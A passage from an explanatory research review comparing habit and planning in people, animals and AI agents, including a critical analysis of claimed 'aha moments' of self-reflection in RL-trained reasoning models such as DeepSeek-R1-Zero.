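value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

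Seventeen people each did about 200 trials, and their choices showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning. Many psychologists went on to use the task to measure how much people plan.

### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues simulated learners on this two-step task and found that planning hardly helps. A simple model-free learner was rewarded 55.8% of the time and a planner 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reaches the same conclusion from its own simulations. Animals are unlikely to make the effort for so little benefit, so Akam and colleagues studied a simplified version with clearer differences between good and bad options. The common transition happens 80% of the time, there is no second choice, and one state gives a reward on 80% of visits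 while the other does so on 20%. These reward probabilities swap from time to time. In this version, the planner was rewarded 64.9% of the time and the simple learner 59.4%.

The simplified task also made it easier to imitate a planner. One of Akam and colleagues' learners treats the result of the last trial as part of the current situation. Model-free training then gives it a fixed rule: choose A after a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, and B otherwise. After choosing A, landing in *b* and winning, it switches to B, as a planner would, but without predicting where B leads. The rule works because a win in *b* is a sign that *b* is currently the good state.

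Only the last trial affects this learner's choices, while a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials, so researchers can tell them apart by looking further back. Another learner keeps a running estimate of which state is currently good and has a fixed response to each possibility. Its choices looked much like a planner's even over several trials, and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a complete model of each strategy to the choices and comparing the fits.

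*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the two-step task that makes such habits useless. The experimenters occasionally reverse the links, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*, and a win in *a* is no longer a lasting reason to choose A. The reversal plays the same role as the trapdoor in the corridor. An artificial agent could still learn a broader habit if it encountered many reversals during training, so the first reversal it encounters is the most informative.

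These results matter for a well-known 2018 finding about neural networks. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network by model-free RL on a two-step task. With its weights frozen, the network made choices in the pattern expected of a planner. But its memory carried information from one trial to the next, so it could have kept a running estimate of which state was good. Its choices alone therefore don't show that it predicted where each option would lead.

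### Apes, ravens and crows

In the 1890s, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would account for it, a rule known as Morgan's canon. Lind applied this kind of reasoning to Mulcahy and Call's tool-saving apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens by showing that the simulated learner, which can't imagine the future, makes much the same choices as the animals.

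Two features of the experiments helped that learner succeed. The animals had practised with the useful object beforehand, and the ravens had learned that the alternatives were worthless, so an animal could pass by picking the object with the best record of reward. The experimenters also kept rewarding correct choices during the tests, so the animals could keep learning. Lind recommends testing without rewards, as in devaluation experiments.

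Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out simple learning. In their last experiment, an ape that brought back the right tool received food without having to use it. If apes saved tools only because tools had led to food, they should have saved them here too, but they brought the right tool only 2 times in 16. Lind replies that the link between tool and food was harder to learn in this version because the apes no longer used the tool just before they ate. That is possible, but Lind's simulation predicted more success than the apes had, so the experiment is still some evidence against simple learning.

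In a 2018 reply to critics of the raven research, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in domains for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated learner meets this definition. Because the definition covers only what an animal achieves, it can't settle the dispute about how the animal achieves it.

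*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) gave the defenders a stronger reply. The team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier studies, and they registered the experiment in advance. Crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform and a hook with a food dispenser. In each trial, a crow saw one of these devices with food in it. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose from five items: the three tools, a ball and a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the device.

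The crows learned this sequence with only the tube, and the researchers then tested them with the platform and the dispenser on alternate trials. A crow that picked the object with the best recent history would take the stick and be wrong every time. Three of the four crows tested chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 trials out of 10, and the fourth in 3, where chance would give 2.

This is much better evidence than a choice between a useful tool and junk, because every tool was right for some device. Boeckle and colleagues don't think associative learning is a likely explanation, but they can't exclude it. The crows had used the stone with the platform during earlier training, so remembering the platform might have made the stone attractive even if they had no thought of returning to it. The researchers suggest letting the crow watch someone remove or destroy the device before choosing a tool.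 A crow that still took the stone would seem to be acting from habit. This would be a revaluation test, similar to the hide-and-seek room that the hiders can't close.

Other evidence is mixed. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* reports on crows that had to take a tool to the right apparatus. To rule out crows working out the answer on the way, the researchers looked only at trials in which a crow went straight to one apparatus. Two birds still chose correctly, one in 12 of 14 trials and the other in 14 of 18. Scrub-jays store food where they expect to get no breakfast, but according to the review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Canada jays don't.

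### Why game agents seldom face these tests

Of the agents tested with LoCA, MuZero comes closest to being a celebrated game agent, but van Seijen and colleagues trained it on MountainCar, not Go. XLand's agent coped when researchers changed its goal partway through an episode, but it received the new goal as an input, so it didn't have to work out what the change meant for its earlier choices.

One obstacle is that researchers usually freeze a game agent before they evaluate it. Unlike a rat, which remembers the food after falling ill, a frozen Breakout agent that sees only the last few frames cannot learn that bricks behind the wall have stopped earning points. Researchers could resume training, but each update changes weights that the network uses in every situation, so its behaviour might shift for reasons unrelated to foresight. To test a frozen agent, they must either make the change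 visible on the screen, as in the proposed Breakout board with bricks only on the right, or use an agent that has a memory and can observe its rewards.

Many games also lack anything like the two flavours of pellet. In Go, only winning counts, so an experimenter who devalued it would leave the agent no reason to play. The experimenter could change the scoring instead, but even AlphaGo might adjust only partly. Its search could score finished games by the new rules, but its value network would still evaluate unfinished positions by the old ones.

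Researchers have had little incentive to overcome these obstacles. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that researchers usually judge model-based methods by how quickly the methods learn a single task. To learn one task quickly, an agent needs a model that is accurate only along the route it normally takes, but revaluation also tests the model's accuracy along routes the agent has stopped taking.

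A fair test for a game agent could combine the rat and crow designs. Researchers would train an agent with memory to fetch keys for chests of several colours. In a side room, the agent would sometimes find that chests of one colour had become empty. During training, only red or blue chests would become empty, so the agent could learn a habit of leaving red and blue keys alone after finding their chests empty. In the test, the green chests would be empty for the first time. An agent that fetches a key because of what is in the chest should leave the green key behind on its first trip.

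## The "aha moment" of reasoning models and the untrained baseline

Rats, crows and game agents can show foresight only through what they do, but a reasoning model also writes out its working before it answers. The working sometimes includes remarks such as "Wait, let's check that again", which can look as if the model sees that its approach will fail and changes course. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had started making such remarks during RL, without anyone teaching it to, and called this an "aha moment".

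There are three separate questions about words such as "wait": whether they appear, whether RL produced them, and whether they cause the model to correct its mistakes. A model could write "wait" often without having learned to do so from RL. RL could also make the word more common without the word improving any answers.

### Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. The result is called a base model, which developers usually then train on examples of good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek skipped this step and applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In this setup, the model is the agent, the text so far is its observation, and each new token is an action.

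The model wrote 16 responses to each question, mostly in maths, coding and logic. A program rewarded a correct final answer, and also rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer as instructed. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's reward r_i with the others for the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

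Suppose four of the 16 responses are correct and get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and we ignore the reward for format. Each correct response then has an advantage A of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes all the tokens in the correct responses more likely, including any "wait" they contain, whether or not it helped. Reflection could therefore start as something the model produces by chance and training then reinforces, like digging a tunnel in Breakout.

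The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses also grew much longer.

### The published example

DeepSeek's example comes from an intermediate version of the model. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1.

The model squared both sides, rearranged, and squared again to get an equation with an x⁴ term. After a gap in the published excerpt, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

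The algebra printed before the interruption is correct. Afterwards the model squares both sides and suggests squaring them again, which it had already done. The excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, which should be (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. So the example shows a model interrupting itself and starting again, but not finding a mistake or a better method. The omitted parts may contain either.

DeepSeek also reports a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during training, and attributes the growth in response length solely to the model's own adaptation. But the researchers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both length and performance jumped as a result. The higher limit could also explain a sudden rise in the use of any word around that step.

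The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a different model and poor evidence for this claim, because before its RL, DeepSeek trained it on reasoning that people and language models had rewritten in a conversational style. DeepSeek says that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect this engineering.

### The same model before RL

A language model with random weights would produce gibberish, so the useful baseline is the base model, which is R1-Zero before RL. DeepSeek says that the base model's training text contained a large amount of written reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it included answers generated by OpenAI's models.

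In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with the instructions DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. The base model already reflected on its work. In one response, it broke off a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Earlier studies had found reflective words in other base models, but hadn't tested the one R1-Zero was trained from.

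Liu and colleagues counted a response as reflective only if a keyword search and a language model both identified it as such. They left "wait" out of the keywords because it produced too many false positives. "Check again" could also mislead, since one response used it to describe trying the next number in a sequence. The language model made different mistakes, so requiring both methods to agree removed some errors from each.

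Their main count includes a question if at least one of its eight responses contains reflection. If each response had a 10% chance of reflection, about 57% of questions would count. The result shows that the base model can reflect, but counting this way can make reflection look more common than it is.

Reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero, so RL did change something. However, R1-Zero's correct responses were also longer, averaging 4,965 characters compared with 621 for the base model. If reflective phrases turned up at random, once per 10,000 characters on average, about 6% of responses of the shorter length would contain one, compared with 39% of the longer ones. Counting phrases per thousand characters would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

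Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when it reflected. They took the questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, since harder questions may lead to both more reflection and more mistakes.

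We'd expect roughly this result if reflection made no difference, though it could also be that reflection helps on some questions and hurts on others. The researchers point out that reflection might also have helped the model explore during training, which a test of the finished model can't detect.

### Longer responses and a gradual rise

The training method can lengthen a model's responses without teaching it to think more carefully, though people often take longer responses as a sign that it has. The usual GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by the response's length, so training discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. If two wrong responses have the same advantage A, one with 100 tokens receives ten times as large a penalty per token as one with 1,000.

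When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, responses still got longer as a small model improved, but they grew less once the improvement slowed. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include the division by length, so it's unclear whether that division affected R1-Zero.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden change in another model. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Its average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. Over the first 1,800 training steps, words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common, with no jump. The model already showed some reflection and checking by step 10.

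The Qwen model had learned to follow instructions before the RL began, so the experiment can't show what RL does to a base model, although the researchers found that the base version improved in almost the same way. A smooth average could also hide sudden changes on particular puzzles, and a gradual rise in this model doesn't rule out a sudden one in R1-Zero. But the Qwen model became much better at the puzzles without a sudden "aha moment", so one seems unnecessary to explain the improvement.

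The words did not reliably indicate good reasoning. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards on average, while those containing "recheck" or "reevaluate" earned lower ones. The hyphen is unlikely to reflect how carefully the model checked its work. Xie and colleagues note that the unhyphenated spelling almost never appeared, so chance may explain the difference in reward.

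### Where RL did add checking

The best evidence that RL can greatly strengthen checking comes from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained ten base models on about 8,000 maths problems each, rewarding only correct answers. They used the language model GPT-4o, rather than word counts, to look for four behaviours, including verifying a result and backtracking from a failed approach.

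In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%, and the average score on six maths tests rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. In one response, the trained model substituted its first solution back into the original expression, found that this solution failed a condition, tried another possibility and got the right answer. This response is much better evidence of useful checking than DeepSeek's example, because we can see what the model tested and why it changed its answer.

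Even here, RL may have amplified a rare behaviour instead of creating it. If the base model verified its work once in 1,000 responses, a single pass through 8,000 problems with eight responses each would produce about 64 examples, and training could reinforce the successful ones.

But RL did more than make the base model's usual answers more reliable. Zeng and colleagues measured how often at least one of *k* attempts at a problem was correct. On two sets of competition problems, the trained Mistral model beat its base model by 13 to 30 percentage points for *k* up to 128. If RL had only taught the model to favour good answers that the base model already produced occasionally, the gap should have shrunk towards zero as *k* increased.

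It's harder to show that checking caused the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B checked their work often from the start, and training hardly changed that, yet their average scores rose from 40.3% to 55.2% and from 45.9% to 61.9%. A small Mistral model improved from 5.3% to 18.6% with no noticeable growth in any of the four behaviours. RL evidently improves accuracy in other ways too, so if a model both checks more and scores higher after training, that doesn't show that the checking raised its score.

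### A million pieces of written reasoning

In the largest of these studies, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on three tasks, and two larger models on maths alone. The tests were 500 MATH problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues, and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a car. They tested copies saved throughout training, at four levels of randomness in token choice, with eight responses per problem. This produced more than a million pieces of written reasoning, which they call traces.

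They counted a shift only if a trace contained a cue from a long list, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and GPT-4o judged that the model had then made a material change, such as switching methods or rejecting an earlier idea. They counted doubtful cases as no shift. On 20 examples, GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of human raters, with a kappa of 0.79. Pairs of human raters agreed less, with a kappa of 0.42, so it isn't always obvious what counts as a shift.

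Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces. The researchers also ran the test on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
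| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, maths | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper also gives a combined accuracy of 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This exaggerates the difference, because about 83% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

The maths results are more informative, but they don't show that shifts cause mistakes. A model may change course because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the estimated penalty for shifting fell from about 18 points to 8 for the smallest model. Even this comparison doesn't fully rule out that explanation, since the model may go wrong in one attempt at a problem and not in another. For crosswords, the apparent benefit of shifting fell from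 about 11 points to 3, which was indistinguishable from zero.

They also defined a stricter "aha" event for each pair of a problem and a saved copy of the model. A pair qualifies if all earlier copies mostly failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and the current copy does better in traces with a shift than it does overall. In maths and crosswords, fewer than 0.6% of pairs qualified under the thresholds they chose. Shifts didn't become more helpful as training went on.

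These are weak tests of the original claim about R1-Zero. RL raised the smallest model's maths score by only four points, so that model may not have changed in the way R1-Zero did. The shifts also weren't entirely spontaneous, since the crossword instructions required the model to begin any reconsideration with "Wait, we need to reconsider."

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are especially doubtful. The paper's main discussion gives R1's rate of shifts in maths as no more than 0.25%, but the detailed results give about 5%. R1 also solved little more than half of the problems, compared with 97.3% in DeepSeek's own test on MATH-500. The instructions set a limit of 750 tokens, whereas DeepSeek allowed 32,768, so R1 may have had too little room to reconsider.

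All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. They are far weaker than current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rates of reflection measured in them may not hold for newer ones.

### Prompting a second look

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulties of comparison by choosing when a model reconsiders. For example, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recorded a model's response to each problem, then ran the model again with an added instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider."

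The smallest model's accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but changed 23,500 correct ones to wrong. Accuracy rose by less than half a point in crosswords and hardly changed in Rush Hour. In maths, Qwen2.5-7B improved by about six points, but Llama 3.1-8B got about four points worse.

The researchers also tested whether a second look helps more when the model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

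H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The researchers averaged H over each response. Shifts that arose without the extra instruction weren't reliably useful, even in the most uncertain fifth of traces. For the smallest model in maths, traces with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than traces without one in that group, and 22.9 points less accurate in the rest.

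Prompting models to reconsider looked more effective. In a follow-up test of the smallest model on maths, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after controlling for the problem and the first answer. Three different wordings of the prompt gave similar results. But uncertainty had no clear effect for Qwen2.5-7B and was associated with worse second answers for Llama 3.1-8B, so the researchers' conclusion that prompting reconsideration under uncertainty reliably improves accuracy is too strong.

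Luck alone can't explain the smallest model's improvement in maths, because trying again should leave average accuracy about the same. But the added instruction might have helped by encouraging the model to work step by step, without any reconsideration. A neutral instruction of similar length would have been a useful control.

### From checking to foresight

Researchers could better test whether "wait" causes correction by editing the reasoning partway through. They would take correct partial solutions and plant an error in half of them. They would then add "Wait" to half of the flawed solutions and half of the correct ones, and let the model continue. If the word triggers checking, it should make the model correct more of the planted errors while seldom making it abandon correct work. If it triggers only a habit of starting again, it should make the model change course about as often in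 correct solutions as in flawed ones.

A model that passed would have shown only that it can find mistakes it has already made, which doesn't require foresight. A Rush Hour puzzle could test foresight more directly, with a model strong enough to solve such puzzles. Researchers would write the first few moves of a plan into the model's reasoning and set up two boards on which all of those moves are legal. The plan works on one board but gets stuck several moves later on the other. A model that reconsiders only when stuck would start the plan the same way on both boards, whereas a model that looks ahead should abandon it on the second board before reaching the dead end.
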